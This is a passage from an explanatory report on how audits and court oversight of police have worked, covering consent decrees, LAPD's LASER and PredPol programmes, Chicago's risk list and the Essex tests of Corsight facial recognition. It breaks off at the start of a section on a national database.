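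Officers' reports on crimes that led to an arrest also grew by 42 words, or 26%, which Campbell attributes partly to officers protecting themselves against complaints. No complaint data were available for the period, so the study cannot show whether officers treated people better in the stops they still made.

### Does scrutiny make crime rise?

In 2015 FBI director James Comey suggested that a "chill wind" had blown through American policing since the killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson and partly explained a rise in violent crime. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, lists Chicago, St. Louis, Baltimore, Cincinnati and Riverside among the cities where officers pulled back after such incidents. On this view, crime rises because scrutiny makes officers withdraw.

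Researchers on the other side accept that officers withdrew in those cities but blame the scandal that usually comes before an investigation. A scandal may also lead residents to stop reporting crimes or refuse to help detectives, and some people may commit more crimes.

*Policing the Police* (2020), by the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, is the best-known attempt to separate the two. It divides investigations by whether a viral incident of police violence came first. The table compares their results with those of other studies.

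| Source of scrutiny | Public scandal? | Police activity | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police union memos in Chicago | No | No change | No change |
| Federal investigation in Seattle | Little outrage | Stops fell 24% | No detectable rise in serious crime |
| Other investigations without a viral incident (Devi and Fryer) | No | No change | Fell |
| Investigations after a viral incident (Devi and Fryer) | Yes | Fell 46% in St. Louis, 54% in Riverside and 90% in Chicago | Rose |
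| Widely reported deaths at police hands, 52 departments | Yes | Arrests for the least serious offences fell by up to 33% | Murders and robberies rose 10% to 17% |

Devi and Fryer's comparison suggests that an investigation does not raise crime by itself. It cannot show what raised crime in the cities with viral incidents, because the publicity, the protests and the investigation came close together. There were also few such cities, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

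*The effect of police oversight on crime and misconduct allegations* (Rivera and Ba, 2023) avoids part of this problem by comparing two kinds of pressure on the Chicago police. The first came from police union memos to members, which led officers to watch their own conduct more closely. The public was not involved, so residents had no reason to behave differently. The researchers compared the periods just before and just after the memos, assuming that little else changed at the same time. Serious complaints fell significantly, while crime and officers' effort did not change.

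The second kind of pressure came from the national scandal over a Chicago officer's killing of Laquan McDonald. Complaints and crime both rose afterward, but angry residents may have been more willing to complain. The fall in complaints after the union memos is stronger evidence, although a union's warning to its own members is a much milder form of oversight than a federal investigation. Officers may also take such a warning more seriously because the union represents them.

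The last row of the table comes from *Intensified Scrutiny and Bureaucratic Effort* (Premkumar, 2020), which covers 2,740 police departments from 2005 to 2016 and counts a death as high-profile if it generated more than 1,000 news articles. Arrests for violent crime did not change after these deaths, as one would expect if officers were avoiding optional encounters but still pursuing serious offenders. In McDonald's case, about a year passed before the public knew much about the killing, and police behaviour barely changed until then, so officers seem to respond more to publicity than to the death itself. But publicity reaches officers and residents at the same time, and Premkumar could not tell whether crime rose because officers withdrew or because the public reacted to the death.

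Officers cut back far more in Chicago than in Seattle, so the size of the withdrawal might matter more than the scandal, but Cincinnati is evidence against that. Lan Shi's 2009 study, which Campbell cites, found that misdemeanour arrests there fell by 22% to 44% after a police killing led to riots in 2001, and that felonies rose. That fall was similar to Seattle's, but Seattle had no riots and no detectable rise in serious crime. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of arrest.

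The evidence favours the view that scandal causes most of the harm. It doesn't rule out that investigations cause some of it, because the Seattle data are consistent with a rise in murders as large as the one Premkumar found. A better test would compare investigated cities with uninvestigated cities that had similar scandals. Campbell concludes that auditors should examine departments before a scandal instead of after one. The same applies to software, because an audit of facial recognition that begins only after a wrongful arrest will start amid the same anger.

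### Is a fall in stops a cost or a benefit?

People on both sides of the dispute often treat less police activity as a loss and disagree only about its cause. Whether it is a loss depends on what the missing stops would have achieved. A stop takes some time and dignity from the person stopped, and occasionally leads to violence. Those harms may be justified if the stop also prevents crime.

The stops that Seattle officers gave up seem to have done little to prevent crime. Stops fell most in neighbourhoods where white residents were a minority, and Campbell's figures suggest that the stops given up there were less likely than average to end in an arrest. Campbell also cites research on New York, where the police nearly eliminated investigative stops without a rise in serious crime, and on Connecticut, where fewer traffic stops of minority drivers had no significant effect on public safety.

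Those findings apply to optional stops, and only when officers are still present. They don't cover a department whose officers answer emergency calls slowly or stop investigating robberies. Evaluators should therefore record which police activities fell, and measure crime in ways that depend little on police effort. Campbell relied mainly on car thefts, because most insurers won't pay without a police report, and also checked fatal crashes and 911 calls.

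### After the monitor leaves

Decrees are meant to be temporary, and there is much less evidence on what happens after they end. Goh notes that researchers disagree about whether reforms last. Chanin (2017) suggests that this depends partly on how cases begin, and criticises the unclear legal standards for investigations and the private settlement talks. Sergeants and residents who had no say in a reform have less reason to defend it once court oversight ends.

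Oakland will soon provide a test of whether court oversight has changed policing. A rookie officer there reported colleagues known as the "Riders" for abuses including planted evidence and false arrests. A class action by 119 people followed, and its settlement put the police department under federal oversight. ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026) reports that the department met all 51 requirements for the first time in May 2026. By September it was again taking too long to investigate serious misconduct. The judge still ended the oversight that month, saying it was important for the court to "get out of the way".

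The department slipped while the monitor was still watching, which is a poor sign for the years ahead. It also had 16 chiefs during oversight, and the city fired one in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had covered up misconduct. But many of the late cases were complex police shootings, and the lawyers for the original plaintiffs did not oppose releasing the department from oversight.

Other judges have been stricter. *Officer shortage, backlog of misconduct cases holding up Baltimore Police consent decree* (Mann, 2026) reports that Judge James Bredar praised Baltimore's progress in October but would not release the department from its decree until it dealt with its shortage of officers and overhauled its disciplinary system. Chicago, under a decree since 2019, has reached preliminary compliance with 99% of the obligations its monitor can assess, according to *Chicago PD reaches preliminary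 compliance milestone with consent decree* (Police1, 2026). Preliminary compliance is only the first of three levels and mostly concerns written policy, so the figure is weak evidence of what officers do on the street.

Late in the process, Baltimore and Oakland had trouble with the discipline requirement. A department can rewrite its policy on force in a few months, but it has to investigate its own officers promptly every year, including after the monitor leaves.

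### What Washington has dropped since 2025

On 21 May 2025, the Department of Justice said it would drop its lawsuits against Louisville and Minneapolis, both of which had agreed to consent decrees that no judge had yet approved. It asked to dismiss them "with prejudice", which would prevent it from bringing the same claims again. It also said it would close investigations of the Louisiana State Police and of police in Phoenix, Trenton, Memphis, Mount Vernon and Oklahoma City, and retract its findings of constitutional violations in all eight places.

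Officials gave two main reasons. They argued that the earlier findings wrongly treated statistical disparities as intentional discrimination and relied on flawed methods and incomplete data. They also said the decrees would have led to years of micromanagement by courts and monitors and possibly cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Kristen Clarke, who had led the civil rights division under President Biden, replied that the findings drew on body-camera footage and information from officers, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Justice Dept. moves to cancel police reform settlements*. Many people on the left also doubt the value of these cases, according to Inquest, a magazine about ending mass incarceration.

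The objection to statistics would seriously hinder oversight of software. An auditor can measure whether a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with Black faces than with white ones, but can't prove the software's intent because it has none.

Decrees that a judge has approved are harder to abandon. The Justice Department said it was reviewing more than a dozen of them, but it would have to persuade a judge to end each one. Baltimore was still under its decree 17 months later. Oakland's oversight did not depend on the Justice Department, because private plaintiffs had brought the case.

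Louisville's mayor, Craig Greenberg, said his administration still accepted the original findings, according to Louisville Public Media (2025), and the Justice Department pointed out that Louisville and Minneapolis were making changes locally. Without a decree, a later mayor of Louisville would not need a federal judge's approval to abandon those changes.

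## What did audits of predictive policing find, and what changed afterwards?

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) adopted predictive policing early, and Los Angeles is one of the few cities where an overseer later examined the records. In August 2018 the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department, told its inspector general to review the department's data programs. The inspector general's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* came out in March 2019 and covers a ranked list of people, a set of patrol zones and PredPol, a commercial forecasting product.

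### How Los Angeles chose people and places

The list and the zones were part of Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. The LAPD designed the programme with a research company, Justice & Security Strategies, and first used it in 2011. By 2018 it had reached 16 of the city's 21 police districts. Its designers compared targeting violent repeat offenders and gang members to removing a tumour with laser surgery.

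The Chronic Offender Program produced the list. Analysts read arrest reports and the cards officers fill in after questioning someone, looking for links to violence or guns, then gave each candidate points.

| Record | Original points | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each gun incident in the past two years |
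| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on record | 5 for each violent arrest in the past two years |
| "Quality police contacts" in the past two years | 1 each | 1 each |

Each Area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points. Officers received a bulletin on each person with their photograph, address, vehicles and arrest history, plus a warning that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. Commanders then assigned officers to follow up, for example by sending a letter, checking parole conditions or knocking on the door.

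Analysts created the LASER zones by mapping gun crimes and drawing boxes around the densest clusters. There were 40 zones by December 2018. Officers were supposed to spend time in them between calls, and location devices in their cars recorded how long they stayed. The department called this time "dosage".

PredPol automated the choice of place. It used ten years of records on the type, place and time of crimes to mark boxes, 500 feet on each side, where car theft or theft from cars was most likely in the next 12 hours. Its founders had adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one crime makes another nearby more likely for a while. In the published version, the expected number of crimes per day in a box is

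μ + Σ θω e^(−ωd)

Here μ is the box's long-run average, and the sum covers every past crime in the box. For each crime, d is the number of days since it happened, θ is the average number of further crimes it triggers, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a box averages 0.01 thefts a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A theft yesterday adds 0.027, which nearly quadruples the expected rate, and half of that increase disappears within a week.

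### What the auditors found

The Chronic Offender database held 637 people when the department stopped using it, and 112 of them had zero points. Some Areas had apparently ignored the points and added people on referrals from detectives or patrol officers. Of the eight Areas the auditors visited, two didn't use the points, five accepted informal referrals, and three had listed people whose only arrests were for property crime.

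The most quoted finding, that 44% of the people on the LAPD's list of chronic offenders had at most one arrest for a violent crime, covers only the 255 of 637 people whose scores were detailed enough for the calculation. Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times story, applies it to the "so-called chronic offenders" in general. The auditors also estimated violent-crime arrests by dividing the points for violence by five, and the 2017 rules gave points only for the past two years, so someone with an older violent record could appear to have none. The 112 people with no points are stronger evidence of a problem, because the department could not justify listing them under its own rules.

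Some bulletins were also missing. The auditors chose 101 active cases for closer review, up to two of the highest scores and three of the lowest in each Area, and received no bulletin for 42 of them. Because they picked extreme cases, the share missing from the whole list could be quite different. The department had no rule about keeping bulletins, so nobody could check what officers had read before they stopped someone. In one Area, the surviving bulletins told officers to stop the person, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

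The auditors sorted 2,250 log entries about people on the list and found that 34% described arrests and 14% described stops, but they usually could not tell whether the list had prompted the arrest or stop. Almost 30% of the people had no entries. When officers went looking for someone on the list, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time. The auditors concluded that the program had limited direct impact on most of these people.

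Activists rejected that conclusion. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had asked for the review, and one of its organisers, Jamie Garcia, complained that it ignored the effect on people's rights, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. The review's stated methods do not include interviews with people on the list. A log entry of "unable to locate" also does not record what the police visit was like for a family.

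The database did not record race, so the auditors looked it up for the person in each active case. About 53% were Latino, 31% were Black and 15% were white, close to the shares among people arrested for serious violent crime. That comparison can show whether the list was more skewed than arrests, but not whether the arrests were fair.

### Why the records could not show an effect on crime

Evaluators can't tell whether patrols in a zone reduce crime unless they know how much patrolling took place. The LAPD's system counted 138,498 patrol hours in the LASER zones in 2018, but 51% came from vehicles that were not in service. Department staff said that an empty parked police car also deters crime. But three Areas had drawn a zone around a police building, so cars in the station's car park counted as patrols and may have supplied up to a third of all the hours.

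The PredPol records were also unreliable. One system measured time in the boxes from codes that officers entered when they arrived and left, and the other used the cars' location devices. For 2018, the codes gave a total of 3,877 hours in Devonshire Area, while the location devices gave 901. In Harbor Area, the totals were 9 and 373 hours. The location devices recorded 24,247 visits to boxes in January 2019, but about 74% lasted less than a minute, and many of these were probably officers driving past on their way somewhere else.

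The crime figures had no clear pattern either. Violent crime fell by 5% in the LASER zones between 2017 and 2018, and by 4% elsewhere in the same Areas. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven Areas and the same or worse in six, which is about what chance would produce. Violent crime was 2% lower than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2018, when patrol hours were up 23%, and 9% lower in the last quarter, when patrol hours were down 17%.

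Even with accurate hours, the program would have been hard to evaluate. Analysts chose the zones because gun crime there was high, so some decline was likely anyway through regression to the mean. Areas also ran the program so differently that a citywide result would have been an average of several programs. The department never settled whether the aim was to remove offenders, which would make an arrest a success, or to deter them, which would make it a failure.

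The main evidence for LASER came from Newton, the first Area to use it, where homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Violent crime fell significantly there but not in 18 other Areas. This comparison is better than a simple before-and-after figure, but it came from Justice & Security Strategies, which had helped design the program and received about $413,000 from its budget. The inspector general knew of no later evaluation, although the program had spread to 15 more Areas.

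### What the department dropped, and why

| Program | What happened | Reason the department gave |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic offender lists | Suspended in August 2018, ended in April 2019 | Criticism, including the audit |
| LASER zones | Ended in April 2019 | Inconsistent data |
| PredPol | Ended in April 2020 | Pandemic budget cuts |

The department suspended the lists before the audit, so the auditors' findings cannot have caused the suspension. In May 2018 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published a critical report, and in July residents and civil liberties groups attacked the programs at a special meeting of the commission. The department then told Areas to stop entering names. It did not announce this, and the public found out only when the audit appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times article *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

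The audit probably had more influence on what happened next. The department had been preparing a new version of the person-based program, with narrower criteria and a right of appeal. Those plans encouraged the auditors, who recommended safeguards instead of abolition. But on 5 April 2019, less than a month after the report, the police chief, Michel Moore, told the commission he would end the lists. Commissioners pressed him further at a public meeting on 9 April, and the next day the department ended the LASER zones as well. Its spokesman said the data were inconsistent, which was the auditors' main complaint.

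The department went further than the auditors had asked. The most plausible explanation is that the audit supplied evidence the department could not easily dispute, while protesters and commissioners made the program hard to continue. Either the audit or the pressure alone might have led only to a revised program.

The department kept PredPol for another year, which supports that reading, because the auditors had found its records just as unreliable. A list of named people is easier to be angry about than a map of boxes. Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* reports that when commissioner Dale Bonner asked Moore, "Why not push the pause button?", Moore replied that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage.

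Moore ended the department's use of PredPol in a memo dated 15 April 2020, citing the city's financial crisis, according to BuzzFeed News. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited community organising instead. The budget explanation looks odd because the auditors had noted that the department was getting PredPol free, but The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes Moore on projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", so the free arrangement may have been about to end. Butt (2026), in *Illusion of AI neutrality*, writes that the department abandoned the software after the audit. The audit did come first, but the 13-month gap and the pandemic make it doubtful that the audit caused the decision.

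Officers still chose whom to watch after the lists ended. Moore's memo said they would focus on people recently released from custody and people who had committed similar crimes before. Officers in several Areas were already making such choices informally, and informal choices leave even fewer records for an auditor.

### Chicago's list of likely victims

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was originally meant to predict who would be killed. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built it with police data. For each person, the first version counted how many co-arrestees had later become homicide victims, and how many other victims had been arrested with any of that person's co-arrestees. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list.

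In *Predictions put into practice*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) followed the people on the Chicago police's list for a year. Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and three of the victims were on the list. The people listed were more than 200 times as likely to be killed as residents without a criminal record, but more than 99% of them were not killed. Saving all three victims would have prevented less than 1% of the city's homicides.

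The researchers compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, giving more weight to those who resembled them most. Being on the list made no detectable difference to whether someone was shot or killed, but people on it were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate rests on nine arrests, and the researchers tested five outcomes, so it could be a chance result. The police offered another explanation, that officers investigating shootings looked for suspects on this list of people in danger.

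Commanders had received almost no instructions on how to use the names, which is the handoff problem Elizabeth Joh described. In more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers watched at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts just told officers to make contact with the people on it.

The study also shows how easily Chicago could have wrongly credited the list with reducing homicides. After introducing the list, the city had about four fewer homicides a month than expected from its earlier trend. The study repeated the calculation as if the list had started in each of the six previous months, and found a larger drop every time. Homicides were already falling, and the list did not speed up the decline.

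When RAND published its results, the police said they were already using version 5. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, but neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions 2 to 5. A department can always say that an evaluation is out of date if it changes the model faster than outsiders can test it.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that everyone arrested in the previous four years had a risk score, a total of 399,412 people in July 2018. Shooting victims who had never been arrested had none. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019. About 16% of the people scored were confirmed gang members, but one district commander guessed 95%.

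A 2015 agreement had entitled the county sheriff to the scores, and officers were writing them into arrest reports, even though police staff told the inspectors that no outside agency could see the scores. People the police had formally warned because of a score could face harsher charges at their next arrest, even if no earlier arrest had led to a conviction.

The police closed the program on 1 November 2019, almost three months before the advisory came out. The inspectors' questions may have contributed, but federal funding ran out that September, and the department did not have its own copy of the algorithm. The budget alone could explain the closure, as it could for PredPol in Los Angeles.

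### How often did the forecasts come true?

Neither inspector general tested the accuracy of place-based forecasts. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, could do so because PredPol had left its predictions for dozens of police departments on an unsecured server. But if officers visit a predicted location and no crime happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. A fair test therefore needs predictions that no officer acted on, and only one of 38 departments, Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough patrol records to identify them.

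The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports results for Plainfield from February to December 2018. Plainfield was unusually well suited to the test because its officers had hardly used the software.

| Crime | Predictions | Reported crimes | Crimes that matched a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 (14%) |
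| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) emphasises that fewer than half a percent of the predictions came true. That figure is an unfair measure of the software's accuracy because the city had only 336 relevant crimes. If each crime could match only one prediction, even a perfect system making 23,631 predictions would have been right about 1.4% of the time. The low rate does show that the company generated far too many predictions for the city, about 80 a day when there was roughly one relevant crime a day. An officer sent to a predicted location would almost never have found a crime there.

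The share of crimes that matched a prediction, 10%, is a better measure of accuracy, but it means little without knowing how a simpler method would have done. The Markup says the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it did not publish a comparison with a simpler method such as a map of the previous year's crimes. The Markup also used slightly larger boxes than the software did, which made the software look more accurate. Plainfield is also just one small city, and unreported crimes could not count as matches.

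### The best evidence for the software

Randomized trials in three LAPD Areas and two districts of Kent, England, compared PredPol's algorithm with police crime analysts. Each day, officers received either the algorithm's map or an analyst's, chosen at random. The inspector general's review reports that crime was almost twice as likely in the places the algorithm picked as in those the analysts picked. Patrols in the algorithm's places reduced crime by an estimated 7.4%. Patrols in the analysts' places reduced it by about half as much, and that reduction was not statistically significant.

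This is good evidence that the algorithm chose places better than the analysts did, because the analysts were a realistic alternative and the assignment was random. The evidence that it reduced crime is weaker, because the 7.4% comes from a model of how crime varied with the time officers spent in the boxes, which nobody randomized. The trials also came from PredPol's founders. At the April 2019 commission meeting, graduate students from the University of California, Los Angeles, asked the commissioners to reject the research because the anthropologist Jeff Brantingham, who co-wrote it, had also co-created the product.

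*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, an outside study by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, compared forecasts of high-risk blocks with the Louisiana city's usual maps of crime hot spots and found no reduction in property crime. The forecasts may not have helped, but the result could also be because the experiment was small and some police districts did not fully carry out the plan. The study tested a different forecasting model, so it does not directly contradict the PredPol trials.

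Another study of the Los Angeles trial found more arrests in the places the algorithm picked, which the study attributed to higher crime there. The share of people from ethnic minorities among those arrested did not change significantly, which suggests the software was no more biased than the analysts. However, the analysts also worked from police records, so both could have been biased in the same way.

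Claims of larger falls in crime usually involve several technologies at once. Forensic Magazine's *Real-time Crime Centers Can Reduce Crime by 40 Percent* describes a RAND study of Chicago's district crime centres, which found an average fall in crime of 5% to 15%. The centres had predictive software, surveillance cameras and gunshot sensors, and any of these could have caused the fall.

### How police records shape the next forecast

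*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that earthquake models work because seismographs detect an earthquake wherever it happens. But police find more crime where they already patrol, so a forecast based on their records can seem to confirm itself in a feedback loop.

The strength of the feedback loop depends on which crimes a department records and how it assigns patrols. Suppose Northside and Southside have equal crime, but police have always sent six patrols to Northside and four to Southside. Each patrol finds two offences a month, and a forecast now assigns all ten patrols based on the previous month's records.

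| Crimes in the records | How the forecast assigns patrols | Patrols in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that patrols find | In proportion to recorded crime | 6 in Northside, 4 in Southside |
| Only those that patrols find | All to the area with more recorded crime | 10 in Northside, 0 in Southside |
| Also 30 a month that residents report in each area | In proportion to recorded crime | 5 in each |
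| Also 30 a month that residents report in each area | All to the area with more recorded crime | 10 in Northside, 0 in Southside |

The original imbalance disappears only when residents report crimes independently of the police and the department spreads its patrols. The problem is worst for drug offences, because patrols find most of them. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) likewise notes that arrests are a particularly poor measure of offending for crimes that officers discover through stop and search.

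The feedback loop should be weaker for car theft, one of the crimes Los Angeles used PredPol to forecast, because victims usually report it and patrols add few records of their own. Patrols might even prevent some thefts, which would lower the next forecast. The Chronic Offender Program was more exposed to the loop, because each "quality" police contact earned a person a point, points put people on the list, and being listed gave officers a reason to contact them. The department later proposed to drop contacts from the scoring.

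Most direct evidence of the feedback loop comes from simulations. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), simulated police in Baltimore started out fairly evenly spread across neighbourhoods and were much more concentrated about a year later. But a simulation assumes that officers go where the software sends them. When The Markup compared forecasts with arrests in 11 departments, the arrest rate in a predicted area was the same whether or not the software had issued a prediction for that day. Officers who ignore the forecasts can't contribute to the loop or benefit from the software.

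The underlying police records may still be skewed. The Markup had earlier found that PredPol's predictions in the 38 places it studied fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Decades of police records can produce such a pattern without a feedback loop. An audit should therefore check separately whether the historical data are skewed and whether the software is making them worse.

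### What police use in 2026

PredPol no longer exists as a company. It renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot sensors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought PredPol's prediction code, but it already owned HunchLab, another forecasting product. A city that signed up for PredPol may therefore now use a different system, which the audits in Plainfield and Los Angeles did not test.

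Other police forces still forecast crime. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* lists a knife crime model at West Midlands Police in England as a system in use. Butt writes that Canadian police still use predictive tools without formal government audits for bias.

Federal agencies are also directing local officers. A 404 Media investigation from September 2026, relayed on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, reported that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data to pick out drivers. They pass the information to local police, who pull over people not suspected of any specific crime. A city inspector general reviewing one of these stops might find only a minor traffic violation in the officer's report, because the prediction that led to the stop came from an agency the city doesn't control.

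## What have audits of police facial recognition found, and what changed afterwards?

Facial recognition is easier to audit than crime forecasting because an auditor can know the right answer in advance. The system should flag a volunteer in a crowd if their photograph is on the watchlist, and any alert for a volunteer who isn't on it is a mistake. British testers have done this several times, and regulators and inspectors have examined how police use the technology. Britain is therefore a good place to see what different audits can find and what police do with the findings.

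### What each kind of audit examines

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tests the accuracy of police facial recognition by running an algorithm on images of people whose identities the laboratory knows. It counts how often the algorithm finds someone who is in the database and how often it suggests a match for someone who isn't. It does this at several match thresholds and for different groups.

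The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audits police forces' data protection practices, such as staff training, how long they keep images and whether they assessed the risks beforehand. The ICO (2025) said when it published the first of these audits that they focus on governance and do not assess the technology in detail. A force with a biased algorithm could therefore still get a good rating.

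Researchers from the University of Cambridge evaluated police facial recognition in the field in Essex, a county east of London. They sent 188 actors past the police force's cameras, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. They also studied who was on the watchlists and whether deployments affected crime. A field test picks up the effects of a force's own equipment and settings, which a laboratory test may miss.

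### What Essex Police claimed

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. The force said the system had produced one false alert in more than 383,000 scans, and that it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above so that false alerts were equally rare in all groups.

According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch traced that threshold to the laboratory's test of a different product, NEC's NeoFace, which the London and South Wales forces use. Scores from different products are not comparable, so the threshold was no evidence about Corsight's software.

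Essex Police had also repeated its supplier's claims that the software was unbiased. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST, the US standards agency that tests face algorithms, held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight cited. A later equality assessment by Essex Police (2026) does list NIST results for a Corsight algorithm, which the supplier had provided, but they dated from July 2022, two years before regular deployments began.

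The claimed rate of one false alert in 383,000 scans includes only the mistakes that officers recognised, and it leaves out everyone on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. Officers told the county's Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent advisory body, that they could not identify those people because the system deletes any face that doesn't match within 0.4 seconds. This protects the privacy of passers-by, but only a test with known faces can then measure how many people the system misses.

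### Two tests of the same software

The Cambridge researchers worked in Essex between January and June 2025. At the force's threshold of 55, on Corsight's own scale, the system recognised 50.7% of the actors on the watchlist. It very rarely flagged the wrong person. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others.

*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (National Physical Laboratory, 2026) reused video from an earlier study the laboratory had done for London's Metropolitan Police (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). For that study, 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets walked past live police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022, about ten times each. The laboratory ran the video through Corsight's software twice. In one run, the watchlist contained the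 volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, so the software should have recognised every volunteer. In the other, it contained only the photographs of other people, so every alert on a volunteer was false.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised when on the watchlist | False alerts, all volunteers | Black women | Black men | Asian volunteers | White volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
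| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 1.76% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 0 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Police watchlists contain far fewer than 180,000 photographs. With 18,000, the laboratory expects a tenth as many false alerts, or about 1 in 5,700 passers-by at threshold 55. National police guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000. At threshold 50, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, so the laboratory judged the software not equitable at that setting. It judged the software equitable at 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

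That second verdict rests on only seven false alerts. The published rates imply that five of them came from one Black woman, whom the software wrongly flagged on about half of her walks. The laboratory acknowledges that seven is too few to reveal a difference between groups. But its criteria treat a difference as acceptable if it isn't statistically significant, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. At the lower thresholds, where there were enough false alerts to compare, Black women had by far the most.

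Essex Police gives a more favourable account of the results in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which states that neither study found evidence of the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively" making false identifications. This is accurate at a threshold of 55 but not at 50 and below, where the laboratory found significant differences.

The results of both studies point towards the software recognising Black people more often, although the studies seem to disagree about this. In the laboratory test at threshold 55, the software recognised 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men who were on the watchlist. The laboratory compared six groups at once and found no significant variation. A rough calculation from its standard errors suggests that the gap between Black and white men would be unlikely to arise by chance, even allowing for the 15 possible pairs of groups. Part of the gap may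 be due to test conditions, though, because more of the Black volunteers walked on the day when recognition worked best.

The bigger disagreement is over how many people the system misses. The laboratory's 89% detection rate is probably close to a best case, because the watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video, the weather was sunny, and the organisers had asked volunteers not to look down at their phones. A real watchlist may contain photographs that are years old. If the Cambridge figure is more accurate, the system misses about half the wanted people who walk past the cameras.

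A higher recognition rate for Black people means that if a Black and a white suspect are wanted for the same offence, the Black suspect is more likely to be caught. This is a different kind of unfairness from false alerts, which can lead police to stop innocent people. Essex points out that false identification has been the main national concern. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, said the finding "warrants further investigation". Members of the ethics committee worried that it could distort crime statistics, a defect that also affects the records behind predictive policing.

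### The pause in Essex

Essex Police paused its facial recognition deployments after 26 August 2025. The force says it did this because of the Cambridge results, while it waited for the laboratory's report, which arrived three months after Cambridge's. The public found out in March 2026, when the ICO published its audit. The ICO's auditors visited in November, after deployments had stopped, so the audit cannot have caused the pause.

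The Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised Essex not to ignore either study. It suggested bringing the two research teams together to work out why their results differed, and planning regular tests. Essex also asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, how to set the threshold. He advised against setting it below 50 without an exceptional need. He also thought the results did not support going above 55, because the system might then miss dangerous offenders.

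Essex Police kept the threshold at 55. According to the laboratory's figures, raising it to 60 would have missed 2.6 more of every 100 wanted people and cut false alerts from seven to two. Choosing between the two settings means judging how much a wrongful stop matters compared with a missed suspect, which can't be done with statistics alone. The police made that judgment about their own tool.

Officers had found that poor watchlist photographs caused most of the false alerts, so the supplier, Corsight, changed the system to reject such photographs. Corsight also said it had reduced the disparity between groups, although Essex had relied on the company's assurances before. The force revised its policies and reviewed its earlier deployments, and found no disparity in what happened after an alert.

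That review can't address the Cambridge finding, which concerns who triggers an alert in the first place. Essex doesn't routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, so it can't tell whether the cameras identify a larger share of the Black people on those lists than of the white people.

Essex Police resumed deployments in spring 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, 22 deployments and 353,000 attempted matches led to 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests. The article draws on a company announcement, so the claim of no false matches comes from a source with an interest in the product.

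### The bias in the national database

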